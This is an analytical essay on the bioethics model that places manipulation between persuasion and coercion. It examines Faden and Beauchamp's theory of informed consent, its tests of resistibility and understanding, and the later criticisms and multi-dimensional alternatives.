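# Manipulation as a Matter of Degree between Persuasion and Coercion

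## What does it mean to put manipulation between persuasion and coercion?

The continuum model orders the ways one person can influence another along a line, with persuasion at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation covering the range between them. The model comes from medical ethics. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) developed it with Nancy King in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, as part of a theory of when a patient's agreement to treatment is the patient's own decision.

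"Influence" here means any way in which one party affects what another believes, wants or does, so arguments, bribes, frowns and threats all count. Persuasion, which many writers call "rational persuasion", is influence by reasons that the other person can weigh and then accept or reject. Coercion is influence by a credible threat that nobody could reasonably expect the person to resist. Manipulation, in this model, is all other influence. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes it as everything in between and notes that this is much wider than the everyday meaning. On this definition, a professor who promises extra credit for attending a lecture manipulates her students, and a man who flatters his partner to cheer her up after a hard day manipulates her, though most people wouldn't say so. Other philosophers use the word more narrowly, for example for trickery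 or hidden influence, and then it usually implies blame.

Autonomy is self-government. In the chapter *Respect for Autonomy* of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress compare the autonomous person to an independent country that runs its own territory and sets its own policies. They call a choice autonomous when a person makes it intentionally, with understanding, and without influences that control the outcome. Informed consent applies this idea to medical treatment and research. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, define it as a person's intentional authorization of a treatment or study, given with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A person can sign a form or stay silent after a doctor's explanation without meeting these conditions.

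A nudge, a newer concept in the same family, is a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding any option or putting a price on it. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the concept about two decades after the 1986 book. The standard medical example is a surgeon who tells a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation instead of saying that 10 percent die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first wording. The surgeon has said nothing false and threatened nobody, yet the wording partly influences the decision. Many nudges therefore fall in the middle of the model, which largely explains why ethicists have since given the middle so much attention.

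### Why medicine needed the distinctions

For most of their history, doctors did not ask for consent in this sense. According to the encyclopedia article *History of Informed Consent*, the phrase "informed consent" first appeared in a 1957 American court decision, and serious discussion of the concept began only around 1972. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges drew up in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, had already made voluntary consent an absolute requirement for research. But most of the scandals that followed in the United States did not involve threats. In the Tuskegee study, which began in the early 1930s, the US Public Health Service followed Black men with untreated syphilis for decades. Nobody told the men what disease they had or that they were part of an experiment. The researchers told them they were getting free treatment for "bad blood". A rule against threats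 alone would not have prohibited this deception.

So if consent counts only when it is voluntary, somebody has to work out which influences spoil it, and threats are the easy part. They also seem to be uncommon at the bedside. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, drew on about 200 video-recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital and picked out ten in which the patient was reluctant to do what the doctor suggested. She describes three of them, and none contains a threat. In one, a man facing a kidney stone operation wanted general anaesthesia, because he dreaded both the needle for a spinal block and being awake during surgery. The doctor asked about his fears with some care. She also kept arguing: the spinal block was the usual choice, he could have sedatives, and general anaesthesia meant so much medication that he would stop breathing, which was scary too. In the end he agreed,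 hesitantly, to the spinal block. Fleisje takes the doctor's reasons to be medically sound. She also thinks it likely that the man agreed because the doctor wanted him to, without having changed his mind. (Her own name for this is "persuading", and she keeps "convincing" for what Faden and Beauchamp call persuasion.)

Recordings from one hospital cannot show how rare threats are elsewhere, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether a threat was made. *Beyond Autonomy* (Bloche, 1996) opens with a pregnant woman who learned in 1988, at a hospital in New York, that she had HIV. By her account, the chief of obstetrics told her that it would be wrong not to have an abortion and that she could no longer get prenatal care at the hospital's high-risk clinic. She had an abortion at another hospital three weeks later, and then sued. The doctor remembered a much less directive conversation and said he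 had referred her to a place better qualified to treat her. Her version comes close to a threat, while his describes advice and a referral, which a patient is free to accept or decline.

### Where the scale came from

The word "continuum" appeared in the official literature before the 1986 book. In 1979 the *Belmont Report*, written by a US national commission on research ethics, said that consent could be made involuntary by coercion, an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance, or by undue influence, an excessive or improper reward or some other overture. It added that such influences form a continuum, and that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion stops and undue influence starts. One of the report's own examples supports the idea of a continuum, because it lists a threat to withdraw health services under undue influence, although this looks very much like the overt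 threat of harm that defines coercion.

Beauchamp wrote about manipulation outside medicine in a 1984 article on advertising. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) cites it, along with an article by Roger Crisp, as an influential argument that advertisements can manipulate when they work by something other than information. His 1986 book with Faden and King has a section on the "condition of noncontrol", the requirement that others not control the person's choice, and a final chapter on coercion, manipulation and persuasion.

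Three cases from that book show the idea most clearly. In each, a doctor wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug.

Faden and Beauchamp compare three patients whose doctors want them to take a drug. The first is convinced by his doctor's reasons, and the second is coerced. The third is intimidated because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced that taking the drug is the best course, but he agrees because he thinks going along will make for a better relationship with her. Faden and Beauchamp say that he acts under a heavy measure of control by the doctor's role and authority. He could refuse, but it would be awkward and harder than for the convinced patient, though not overwhelmingly difficult, as it is for the coerced one. They call cases like this manipulation.

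The model spread largely through teaching. Bloche reported in 1996 that medical ethicists and clinicians had been learning from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook for nearly a generation. The textbook makes freedom from controlling influence a condition of autonomous choice, and treats it as a matter of degree. By 2012 Blumenthal-Barby called the division into persuasion, manipulation and coercion the predominant one in bioethics. Fleisje still starts from it in 2023, and she describes a version that Oxman and colleagues adapted for public health messages, with plain informing at the uncontrolled end, followed by recommending and then persuading. Despite the model's success in teaching, *Voluntariness of consent to research* (2009) complained that researchers had so far conceptualized and studied voluntariness poorly.

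### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that persuasion, manipulation and coercion lie on a continuum may be claiming any of the following:

1. Influences can be ranked.
2. They shade into one another without gaps.
3. A single quantity, such as control, does the ranking.
4. The further along the scale an influence lies, the worse it is morally.

People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but they shouldn't. The claims are linked in only two ways. A single quantity gives a ranking, as height ranks people, and the moral claim requires some order. Otherwise, each claim can hold where the others fail, as the example of the patients and the drug shows.

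The claim that the three cases can be ranked is the easiest to accept. Nearly everyone would put the convinced patient first, the intimidated patient next and the coerced patient last, before hearing any theory. But a ranking doesn't show that there is anything between the ranks, just as runners finishing first and second doesn't mean there are places in between. It also doesn't show what the patients are being ranked by. They fall in the same order by how hard it was to refuse, by how much the doctor's wishes shaped the outcome, and by how bad she had made the consequences of refusing. Three well-separated cases are too few to determine which of these the ranking reflects.

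The no-gaps claim looks plausible between the intimidated patient and the coerced one, because it is easy to fill in steps: the doctor sighs, then turns cold, then hints that appointments may be hard to come by, then says she will drop him. The same procedure fails between the intimidated patient and the convinced one. If the doctor's displeasure decreases a little at a time, the intimidated patient does not gradually become convinced. At some point he stops agreeing to take the drug. To get from him to the convinced patient, you have to change why he agrees. In the cases in between, the patient is partly won over by the arguments and partly anxious to please, in any proportion. These cases vary smoothly, but that is no evidence for a single quantity, because both the influence of the reasons and the influence of the doctor's mood are changing.

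Small steps between cases are not evidence that the cases can be ranked. Suppose one doctor intimidates her patient into taking a drug by sulking, and another gets hers to take it by hiding a side effect. The second doctor is friendly throughout, and her patient feels no pressure. We could imagine a series of doctors between them who sulk a little and hide a little, with differences as small as we like. It still wouldn't be obvious whether the deceived patient's case or the intimidated patient's is closer to coercion.

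Control could also be a single quantity that comes in a handful of levels rather than varying smoothly. The doctor has either made a threat or she hasn't, and someone might hold that making one moves the patient up a whole level, however gently she phrases it.

The single-quantity claim also has a practical problem, because people who agree there is a scale disagree about what it measures. For Faden and Beauchamp it is control. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation presents a version in which it is pressure: persuasion exerts none, coercion exerts the maximum, and manipulation falls somewhere in between. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the entry quotes, has a "spectrum of force" that runs from outright compulsion down through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. These scales do not always give the same order. Suppose the doctor offers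 the patient fifty dollars to take the drug. Faden and Beauchamp count a successful offer as manipulation, which puts it closer to coercion than persuasion is. Feinberg puts enticement on the gentler side of persuasion. Whether money is a stronger influence than a good argument therefore depends on which quantity the scale measures.

The model has probably had the most effect on moral judgments. Blumenthal-Barby describes the standard view in bioethics as holding that persuasion is always permissible and coercion almost never is, apart from a few cases such as a person who poses an imminent danger to others. Manipulation falls in between and is treated as suspect. Faden herself refused to infer this moral ranking from the scale. In a 1992 letter that Bloche quotes, she wrote that no moral conclusion necessarily follows from classifying a policy as coercion or manipulation, since some coercive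 policies will be justified and others will not. The drug cases support her view. If the coerced patient has a deadly and contagious infection, and the intimidating doctor gets a share of the drug's profits, the milder influence is arguably the worse one, though neither patient has moved on the scale. Even someone who thinks that coercing the patient is worse than intimidating him, and intimidating him worse than convincing him, could hold that threats and sulks are wrong for quite different reasons, with no common quantity behind the verdicts.

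Bloche isn't satisfied with Faden's separation of the two questions. He notes that many writers treat coercion as wrong by definition, or at least presumptively wrong, and he does not think this is just sloppiness. His sharper point is about how anyone places a case on the scale. The intimidated patient gave in, so the claim that he could have refused is about something that did not happen. Bloche argues that nobody can judge this claim without some standard for how much pressure a person *ought* to withstand. If he is right, placing the case on the scale already requires a moral judgement about how much of a doctor's temper a patient should be able to stand up to.

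## How did Faden and Beauchamp turn control into a scale?

Faden and Beauchamp have an answer to Bloche's objection, but it depends on the rest of their theory. The theory starts with what makes a choice the chooser's own, then considers how influences can undermine that.

The theory's scale of control rates individual decisions, not the people who make them. A man who manages his own life well may still sign a consent form without reading it. Beauchamp and Childress use this case in *Respect for Autonomy*, in the 2013 edition of their textbook, to separate the ability to decide from its use. The man may have made a sound decision to trust his doctor, but he hasn't authorized the operation, because he doesn't know what it involves. Conversely, a patient in a mental institution whom a court has declared incompetent can still choose his meals, refuse a drug or make a phone call, and those choices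 can be his own.

### Three conditions, two of them graded

An autonomous choice requires intention, understanding and freedom from control. Intention is all or nothing. The person needs some idea of what she is doing, and her act has to match that idea, even if the result disappoints her. Even reaching for a glass of water counts, according to Osamor and Grady (2018) in *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare*. An act can be intentional even if the person wishes she didn't have to do it. A patient who takes a drug because his doctor has threatened to stop treating him takes it intentionally. If a nurse had hidden the drug in his jam, he would have intentionally eaten the jam but not intentionally taken the drug. Persuasion and coercion both produce intentional acts, so intention does not distinguish them.

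Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Osamor and Grady give the example of a woman facing a mastectomy, who must understand that the surgeon will remove her breasts but need not know which technique he will use. Threats can be more or less severe, and a mental illness can take over a person's decisions to varying degrees. Beauchamp and Childress point to children, who begin life almost wholly under other people's control and slowly get better at resisting, understanding and deciding.

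Hardly anybody reaches the top of either scale. If consent required complete understanding, doctors could never obtain it, so Beauchamp and Faden, in *Informed Consent*, ask only for "substantial" understanding and absence of control, meaning enough for the choice to count as the person's own. The premise, which Beauchamp and Childress state outright, is that the everyday choices of generally competent people are autonomous. Any standard that most of these choices fail must therefore be too high. Much of the theory depends on this assumption. They set no numerical cut-off for "substantial". The cut-off can differ between deciding about surgery, choosing a university and hiring an employee, and they think the purpose of the decision keeps it from being arbitrary.

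A choice has to pass both cut-offs, so extra understanding does not make up for too little freedom. Suppose a surgeon needs an operation that she has performed a hundred times. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a physician in her position could give informed consent without any explanation. But if the head of her hospital makes her agree by threatening to end her career, and she cannot resist the threat, she has not given informed consent, despite her expert knowledge.

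The theory gives less guidance on how to combine the two scales. Beauchamp and Childress write that acts are autonomous by degrees, "as a function" of understanding and noncontrol, but they never specify the function. Suppose one patient understands her treatment thoroughly but her husband nags her, while another understands hers only fairly well and nobody nags her. Both may have substantial autonomy, but the theory doesn't settle which of them has more.

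Some philosophers add a further condition for autonomy, authenticity, which requires that the desires behind a choice really be the person's own. Gerald Dworkin, for instance, takes autonomy to be the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. On this view, an alcoholic who wants a drink but also wants to stop wanting it does not act autonomously when he drinks. Beauchamp and Childress object that an addict's craving can be strong enough to make him approve of his drinking. They also object that the condition would exclude too many ordinary choices. People buy snacks without reflecting on their desire for them, and a man may cheat on his wife while wishing he were not that sort of person, yet most of us would say that they made their own choices. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* accepts Beauchamp and Childress's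 conditions but tries to add authenticity to them. Faden and Beauchamp discuss authenticity at the end of their chapter on autonomy but leave it out of the account of consent that follows.

That account is in the next chapter, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, of the 1986 book, and it adds the requirement that a patient authorize the doctor, not just agree. A patient called John may go along with his doctor's orders without giving permission, as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. To consent, John has to use his own authority to let the doctor proceed, and accept some responsibility for what follows.

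Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous consent from consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees to give a kidney to her identical twin. She is well informed and has expected the request for years. But the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital. Carol's consent is substantially autonomous but has no legal effect. The scale of control belongs to the theory of autonomous consent, so where an influence falls on it doesn't determine whether a court will accept the consent.

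### Threats, reasons and the rest

The final chapter of the 1986 book counts a threat as coercion only if it is deliberate and irresistible. A threat that the patient could resist isn't coercion, even if he gives in to it. An offer isn't coercion either, however tempting, although some later papers, including *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, refer to irresistible "threats or offers". A patient whose illness or poverty leaves him only one tolerable option hasn't been coerced, because nobody has deliberately threatened him. Bloche therefore classes the theory among models that require "a purposeful autonomy-negating agent".

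Persuasion has to end in a belief that the person freely accepts as her own, as in another of Fleisje's recorded conversations. A woman with colorectal cancer could choose between two equally effective drug treatments, Fliri and Flox. The doctor suggested Flox, because Fliri can cause diarrhoea and the woman's medical history put her at particular risk. She preferred Fliri, because she thought she could handle diarrhoea and another doctor had told her that Flox causes numbness in the arms and legs that can leave people incapacitated. The doctor explained that diarrhoea could become very serious and that there were ways to avoid severe numbness, such as starting the treatment gradually. The woman then chose Flox, saying that it felt best and that this doctor had told her more than the last one.

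Fleisje admits that nobody can be certain the woman really changed her mind. She also notes that the arguments may have worked partly by calming a fear. This can still count as persuasion, because the fear rested on what the woman believed about Flox, and the doctor gave her reasons to believe something else.

In a 1986 definition quoted by Osamor and Grady, Faden and Beauchamp call manipulation a "catch-all category" for intentional and successful influence that either alters a person's actual choices without coercion or alters how she perceives them without persuasion. Their final chapter divides manipulation into three kinds, according to whether it works on the options, the information or the person's psychology.

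Osamor and Grady imagine a woman deciding whether to have breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. Her partner wants her to have it and influences her by limiting what he will help pay for. This is manipulation of options, because it changes the choice she faces. If he will pay only towards reconstruction, for example, she would have to pay for an external prosthesis without his help. Improving an option also counts, and Blumenthal-Barby lists incentives and even "increasing options" among the things the 1986 category includes.

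Manipulation of information changes what a person thinks the options are without changing the options themselves. In a real case from the textbook, a man with an incurable, inoperable cancer asked his doctor, "I don't have cancer, do I?" The doctor told him that he was as good as he had been ten years before. Beauchamp and Childress object that the lie denied him facts he may have needed to decide what to do next.

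Psychological manipulation influences a person by means other than changing their options or information. Blumenthal-Barby lists flattery, guilt and subliminal suggestion among its forms. In *Blurred lines*, a 2023 study of home-based care, staff described sweet-talking and coaxing patients over time until they accepted what the staff preferred. This coaxing is psychological manipulation if it gives the patient no new reason to accept and he gives way because the carer is kind and keeps raising the subject.

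By definition, all three kinds of influence must succeed. If the woman with cancer had kept to Fliri, the doctor would only have tried to persuade her. So nobody can classify an influence just by listening to the speaker. The same words may persuade one patient, influence another only through the doctor's standing, and have no effect on a third.

### The line inside manipulation

Coercion always controls a person and persuasion never does, but Faden and Beauchamp hold that manipulation varies in how much it controls. Blumenthal-Barby quotes them as writing that "some manipulative influences are controlling", while others leave room for autonomous action. The line between controlling and noncontrolling influences therefore falls within manipulation, and a patient whose doctor has manipulated her may still have properly consented.

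Faden and Beauchamp use two tests to decide which side of the line a case falls on. One is how hard the person finds the influence to resist, and the other is how much it damages her substantial understanding.

The partner's money shows how the resistibility test works. Osamor and Grady hold that the woman's decision may still be autonomous enough if she adequately understands her options and knows she can choose something other than what he wants. Suppose, though, that she has no income, he controls the household's savings, and she has nobody else to ask. He makes the same remark about what he will pay for, and she finds it very hard to go against him. The kind of influence is the same, since he has still only altered her options, but it is now hard enough to resist that it counts as controlling.

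Manipulation of information is judged mainly by the understanding test. A patient who hears only the survival rate for an operation can work out the death rate, and may understand the risk well enough. The man who was told that he was as good as ten years ago could not work out the truth from what he heard. He was under no pressure, so a test of resistance alone would miss his case, and Blumenthal-Barby criticizes the resistibility test for missing cases like this.

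This involves some double counting. Substantial understanding is already a separate condition of autonomous choice, so a lie that destroys it makes the choice nonautonomous whether or not the lie also counts as controlling. Faden and Beauchamp can accept this because the verdict is the same either way. But the middle of their scale then measures both pressure and misunderstanding, and only pressure obviously connects it to the coercion at the end.

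Writers who adopt the three categories often omit the line Faden and Beauchamp drew within manipulation. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (2025) places acts of manipulation, as the 1986 book defines them, clearly within the human rights category of "coercive or otherwise involuntary care" when the treatment is sterilization. But its list of such acts, borrowed from Blumenthal-Barby, includes increasing a person's options. Taken literally, this means that a clinic that began to offer sterilization, hoping that some women would choose it, would be giving them involuntary care. A blanket rule may be wise in this setting, given how often doctors have sterilized women against their will, but it does not follow from the theory.

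*Blurred lines* makes the opposite mistake. It places sweet-talking and coaxing at around "persuasion" on the scale, partly because the staff act for the patient's well-being. But the 1986 definitions do not depend on whether the influencer means well, and coaxing that offers no reasons cannot be persuasion. If the staff's practice seems fairly harmless, it can be classed as manipulation that the patient can easily resist, which, on Faden and Beauchamp's theory, still leaves the patient free.

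### Whose resistance counts

How hard it is to resist a threat or a coaxing voice depends on the person. Faden and Beauchamp judge this by the actual patient rather than an average or reasonable one, in a section of their final chapter called "A Subjective Criterion of Resistibility".

A case from the textbook shows why this matters. A woman in hospital with an acute disc problem wanted to control her back pain with a brace, which had worked for her before. Her physician, an eminent surgeon and the only one in the city suited to treat her, steadfastly urged an operation. When he asked her to sign the permit, she was psychologically unable to refuse. Her illness had raised both her hopes and her fears, and she had a deferential personality.

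In another example, the same surgeon sees a patient who has the same disc problem and also prefers a brace. He makes the same argument in the same tone and holds out the same form. This patient was a ward nurse for thirty years and has seen many eminent surgeons be wrong. She tells him she'll try the brace for two months and ring him if it doesn't help.

By the standard of an average patient, both women get the same verdict, because the surgeon did the same thing to both. If most patients could have refused him, he controlled neither woman, and the first woman's signature is valid even though she could not have withheld it. By the subjective standard, he controlled the first woman but not the nurse. This seems the better answer if the question is whether the consent was the woman's own. The average standard is better suited to deciding whether to blame the surgeon, who may not have known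 that his patient was unable to refuse. Since Faden and Beauchamp are analysing consent, their choice of the subjective standard makes sense.

Osamor and Grady say that a woman who chooses reconstruction because her partner threatens to leave her has been coerced. Under the 1986 definition, however, she was coerced only if she could not resist the threat. If she could have let him leave but decided that the operation was less trouble, he manipulated her options, and she may have kept enough freedom for the choice to be hers.

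The subjective standard answers Bloche's objection, because we can ask whether this woman could have refused without deciding how much pressure a patient ought to withstand. His objection is stronger against the average standard, because what we expect of a "reasonable" patient depends partly on what we think she should put up with. But the subjective standard is hard to apply. The surgeon cannot tell from his own words whether he is controlling his patient, and once she has signed, even she may not know whether she could have refused. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) goes further and treats easy resistibility as only an imperfect proxy for what matters, the absence of illegitimate control.

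### The textbook and the 2011 restatement

The textbook and the 1986 book share the three conditions, and their definitions of influence are close but not identical. By 1994 the textbook defined coercion as the intentional use of a credible and severe threat of harm or force to control another person, no longer using the word "irresistible". Because severity is a feature of the threat, a reader could take this definition to cover any grave threat, even one that a very stubborn patient ignores. But Osamor and Grady quote a further statement that coercion occurs only if the threat "displaces a person's self-directed course of action". On that reading the stubborn patient has not been coerced, so the two definitions probably differ only in wording.

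A larger difference concerns where control can come from. The 1986 definition of consent requires the substantial absence of control "by others". Beauchamp and Childress also concentrate on other people, but they count internal states, such as mental illness, among the influences that can deprive a person of self-direction. They say that the woman with the bad back was generally competent but not competent to choose on that occasion, which locates the problem in her rather than in control by the surgeon. Under the 1986 scheme, the surgeon's conduct would be controlling manipulation if he knew that she could not stand up to him and relied on it. If he simply believed in the operation and said so, he did not manipulate her, since manipulation has to be intentional. Nor did he persuade her, since she still wanted the brace. She agreed out of deference, and the textbook's verdict that she was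 not competent to choose handles this version better.

Twenty-five years after the 1986 book, Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) took up a narrower topic than autonomy in *The concept of voluntary consent*. They argue that an action is voluntary if and only if it is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences. Understanding is no longer part of the definition, so a person can act voluntarily on a poor grasp of the facts. This removes the double counting but makes concealment harder to classify. When a doctor conceals a side effect, damage to understanding, one of the two old tests, no longer bears directly on whether the patient acted voluntarily. Either the concealment is itself a form of control, which must be explained without relying on pressure, or the patient took the drug voluntarily and the consent fails on other grounds.

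Nelson and colleagues again reject authenticity as a condition. They are more open than the definition of coercion might suggest to the idea that constraining situations nobody arranged can undermine voluntariness. Whether they do, they write, depends on the circumstances and on the person's psychological capacities. This matters in research with people who have few alternatives. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* argues that social circumstances, and the beliefs they give rise to, can press someone into enrolling in a trial even though he has not lost his capacity for self-control and nobody has threatened or deceived him. An account that recognized only control by other people and mental illness would have to call his enrolment voluntary. The 2011 account leaves the question open, so the researcher has to consider the particular person. Nelson and colleagues also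 propose a questionnaire for finding out how much control people feel they had.

They also claim that their theory, unlike other treatments in bioethics, is not value-laden. This is plausible for the scale itself. How hard the woman with the bad back found it to refuse is a fact about her, even if it is hard to discover, and it would be the same fact if the surgeon had been trying to sell her a car. But deciding how much freedom from control counts as "substantial" requires value judgments. Beauchamp and Childress hold that the objectives of a decision have to determine how much is enough, and anyone who sets that level for spinal surgery has to weigh how bad it would be to operate on a woman who didn't really agree against how bad it would be to turn away one who did. So two doctors could agree on how difficult it was for her to say no and still disagree about whether to operate.

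## Do all forms of influence fit on one line?

How hard a patient finds it to say no looks like a single quantity, so a line would suit control well if control were only that. But a patient can be controlled without ever wanting to say no. Suppose a change of diet would lower a man's blood pressure about as well as a drug. His doctor prefers the drug and doesn't mention the diet, and he takes the prescription. Nobody pressed him, and he could easily have refused. If we go by resistibility, he belongs right next to a patient whose doctor convinced him with good reasons, even though his own doctor more or less made the decision for him.

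Blumenthal-Barby objects to the resistibility test because of cases like this. A hidden influence can be weak and still be a problem, because the person doesn't know about it.

Defenders of the test can answer that nobody can resist an influence he can't detect. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, finds two readings of "easy to resist" in the debate about nudges. Some writers mean that refusing takes no special effort or fortitude. Others mean that it takes no special psychological skill, which would make a subliminal advertisement very hard to resist, since only an expert would know how. If we adopt the skill reading, the man with the prescription moves up the scale, but much too far. He had no chance of resisting an omission he couldn't detect, so he ranks alongside somebody with a gun to his head. So does anyone who has believed a friend's convincing excuse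 for being late. "Resistibility" also covers two quantities that vary separately, because defying a mugger takes great courage but no skill in spotting the threat, while resisting a subliminal message takes a good deal of skill in spotting it but no courage.

### Changing the options or changing the decision

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, gives a reason to expect this. Coercion, he writes, interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A doctor who threatens to drop her patient unless he takes a drug has removed his option of refusing the drug and keeping the doctor. His reasoning still works, and if he now takes the drug he has probably reasoned correctly. The doctor who keeps quiet about the diet has removed no options, since her patient could start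 the diet tomorrow, but she has spoiled his way of choosing. On this account, manipulation isn't a weaker form of coercion, because the two interfere with different things.

Raz's contrast is too simple to serve as a definition. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) describes a man, Peter, who invites his friend John to an expensive restaurant, planning to "forget" his wallet. Peter knows that John would never walk out on a bill, and John pays for both of them. By then John is reasoning perfectly well, since paying is the best choice Peter has left him. Yet most people would say that Peter manipulated him, and he did it by changing John's options.

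Mandava and Millum therefore use the contrast as one side of a grid. An influence can change a person's options or how he perceives them, and it can respect or disrespect his autonomy in doing so. Persuasion changes perceptions respectfully, and an honest offer, such as twenty dollars for washing a car, changes options respectfully. Coercion and Peter's trick with the wallet change options disrespectfully. Lies and what Mandava and Millum call motivational manipulation change perceptions disrespectfully. Their example of motivational manipulation is a Hare Krishna member who hands a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting his society, but she feels bad about walking on with the flower in her hand, so she pays. The grid does not place this kind of manipulation partway between persuasion and coercion.

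Faden and Beauchamp can answer the objection about hidden influence with their other test, whether the influence damages understanding. The man with the prescription has a real complaint by that test, because he doesn't know he could have managed without the drug.

Blumenthal-Barby thinks this second test is too broad. She takes an example from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor about the English explorer Martin Frobisher, who went on voyages to collect gold and brought back fool's gold. He badly misunderstood what he was doing, but he was still fully in charge of his expeditions. She also compares two patients who each agree to an operation without knowing its risks. The first doesn't know them because the operation is new and nobody knows them yet. The second doesn't know them because her doctor hid them to get her agreement. The patients may be equally ignorant, but only the second patient's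 doctor has imposed his will on anybody. Some philosophers deny that this difference matters for autonomy. Harry Frankfurt holds that causes outside our control shape us all the time, and that it is irrelevant whether nature or another person arranged them. Blumenthal-Barby tentatively answers that people are more likely to disown a decision when they learn that somebody else was steering it. If she is right, the test has to measure how much the influencer has reduced a person's understanding, rather than how little that person understands.

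With that correction the reply works, but it has a cost, which some invented scores can make plain. Give every influence a mark from 0 to 10 for pressure and another for damage to understanding. The doctor who openly threatens to drop her patient gets 8 for pressure and 0 for damage, because he knows exactly where he stands. The doctor who conceals the diet gets 0 for pressure and 6 for damage. A doctor who gives good reasons gets 0 for both. To put all of them on one line, somebody has to turn each pair of marks into a single number. The obvious way is a weighted average:

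control = *w* × pressure + (1 − *w*) × damage

*w* is the weight given to pressure, between 0 and 1. The threat scores 8*w* and the concealed option scores 6(1 − *w*).

| Weight on pressure | Weight on damage | Open threat | Concealed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 4.5 |

The threat ranks as more controlling in the top two rows, and the concealed option does in the bottom row. They tie when 8*w* = 6(1 − *w*), at *w* = 3/7, or about 0.43. The scores are made up, but the order would reverse at some weight for any pair in which one influence scores only on pressure and the other only on damage.

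Other ways of combining the marks don't help. If we take the higher of the two, the threat ranks above the concealment, 8 to 6, but this assumes that an 8 for fear is worse than a 6 for ignorance, and fear and ignorance have no common unit. If we multiply the marks, both doctors get 0, the same as the doctor with the good reasons. Some pairs can still be ranked. A milder threat, with 4 for pressure and 0 for damage, ranks below the severe one as long as pressure counts for anything. A doctor who threatens and conceals, with 8 and 6, ranks above both of her colleagues as long as both measures count. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking until somebody chooses the weights.

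One natural way to set the weights is by how much an influence raises the chance that the person does what the influencer wants. This measure would rank threats, omissions and arguments on one line, but not the line that Faden and Beauchamp need, because it would put a very good argument at the coercion end. For example, telling a man who has been refusing an antibiotic that the infection will kill him without it may raise his chance of taking it from almost nothing to almost certain.

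This matters less for consent than it might seem, because a choice has to pass both of the theory's cut-offs. The man who didn't hear about the diet falls short on understanding and the threatened man on freedom, so we don't need to work out which of them the doctor controlled more. But manipulation doesn't always lie below coercion, since a well-chosen omission can determine what a patient does as completely as a threat can.

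Some philosophers accept this and use more than one dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a space with rational persuasion in one corner. One side runs from there through increasing pressure to coercion, and another runs through increasing deceit to outright lying. Manipulation fills the area between them. Sapir Handelman (2009) proposed something similar and added a third dimension for the level of control. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) likewise places manipulation between rational persuasion, deception and coercion. This separates peer pressure without lies from misdirection without pressure. Faden and Beauchamp used "control" as the name of the whole line, but treating it as a separate dimension could be useful. The same lie from the same doctor controls a patient in a remote village with nobody else to ask far more than a patient whose sister is a nurse. However,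 each added dimension means that more pairs of influences cannot be ranked.

People can still rank influences when a researcher asks them to. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to imagine a persuader who wanted their money, their unpaid work or their help with a theft. The participants placed 40 techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). Logical reasons averaged 1.9, compliments 3.6, guilt-tripping 4.5 and threats 6.6. However, the researchers had supplied this continuum, and participants could say that they were unsure but not that two techniques differed in kind.

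Participants also judged how much choice each technique would leave them and how well it would hide the speaker's intentions. On average, the ten techniques nearest to coercion were rated as leaving somewhat less choice than the ten nearest to persuasion. But participants put the use of anger well up the scale, at 4.9, and thought it would leave them slightly more choice than logical reasons would. They thought friendliness, humour and personal disclosure, which all rank as gentler than manipulation, hid intentions best, and threats hid them least. People who placed techniques nearer to coercion also tended to rate them as more harmful, with a correlation of 0.42, but no such link appeared for lack of choice or hidden intentions. Participants may have been ranking the techniques largely by how nasty they seemed. When Muir and colleagues sorted the ratings statistically, they found two groups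 instead of three, with manipulation and coercion combined in one and persuasion in the other. Ten of the 40 techniques, including promises of a reward and emotional pleas, fitted both groups about equally well.

### The crowded middle

Even if somebody settled the weights, the middle of the line would group very different acts together. A man who wears his best suit to a job interview offers the panel no argument and threatens nobody, so if the suit helps, he has manipulated them by the 1986 definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the suit can't really count as a reason, because what someone wears on one occasion is poor evidence of what he is like day to day. Blumenthal-Barby's professor with the extra credit belongs in the same category, as do the husband who flatters his partner and the man who convinces his wife that she is losing her mind.

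This need not trouble Faden and Beauchamp, who called manipulation a catch-all category. Philosophers can use a word as they like if they say so. But the definition causes problems when someone makes moral claims about everything in the category. If manipulation is all influence besides persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by giving reasons, and even wearing a suit to make a good impression is wrong. Treating the word as morally neutral avoids that conclusion, but it leaves unexplained what separates innocent manipulation from wrongful manipulation, which is what people wanted to know.

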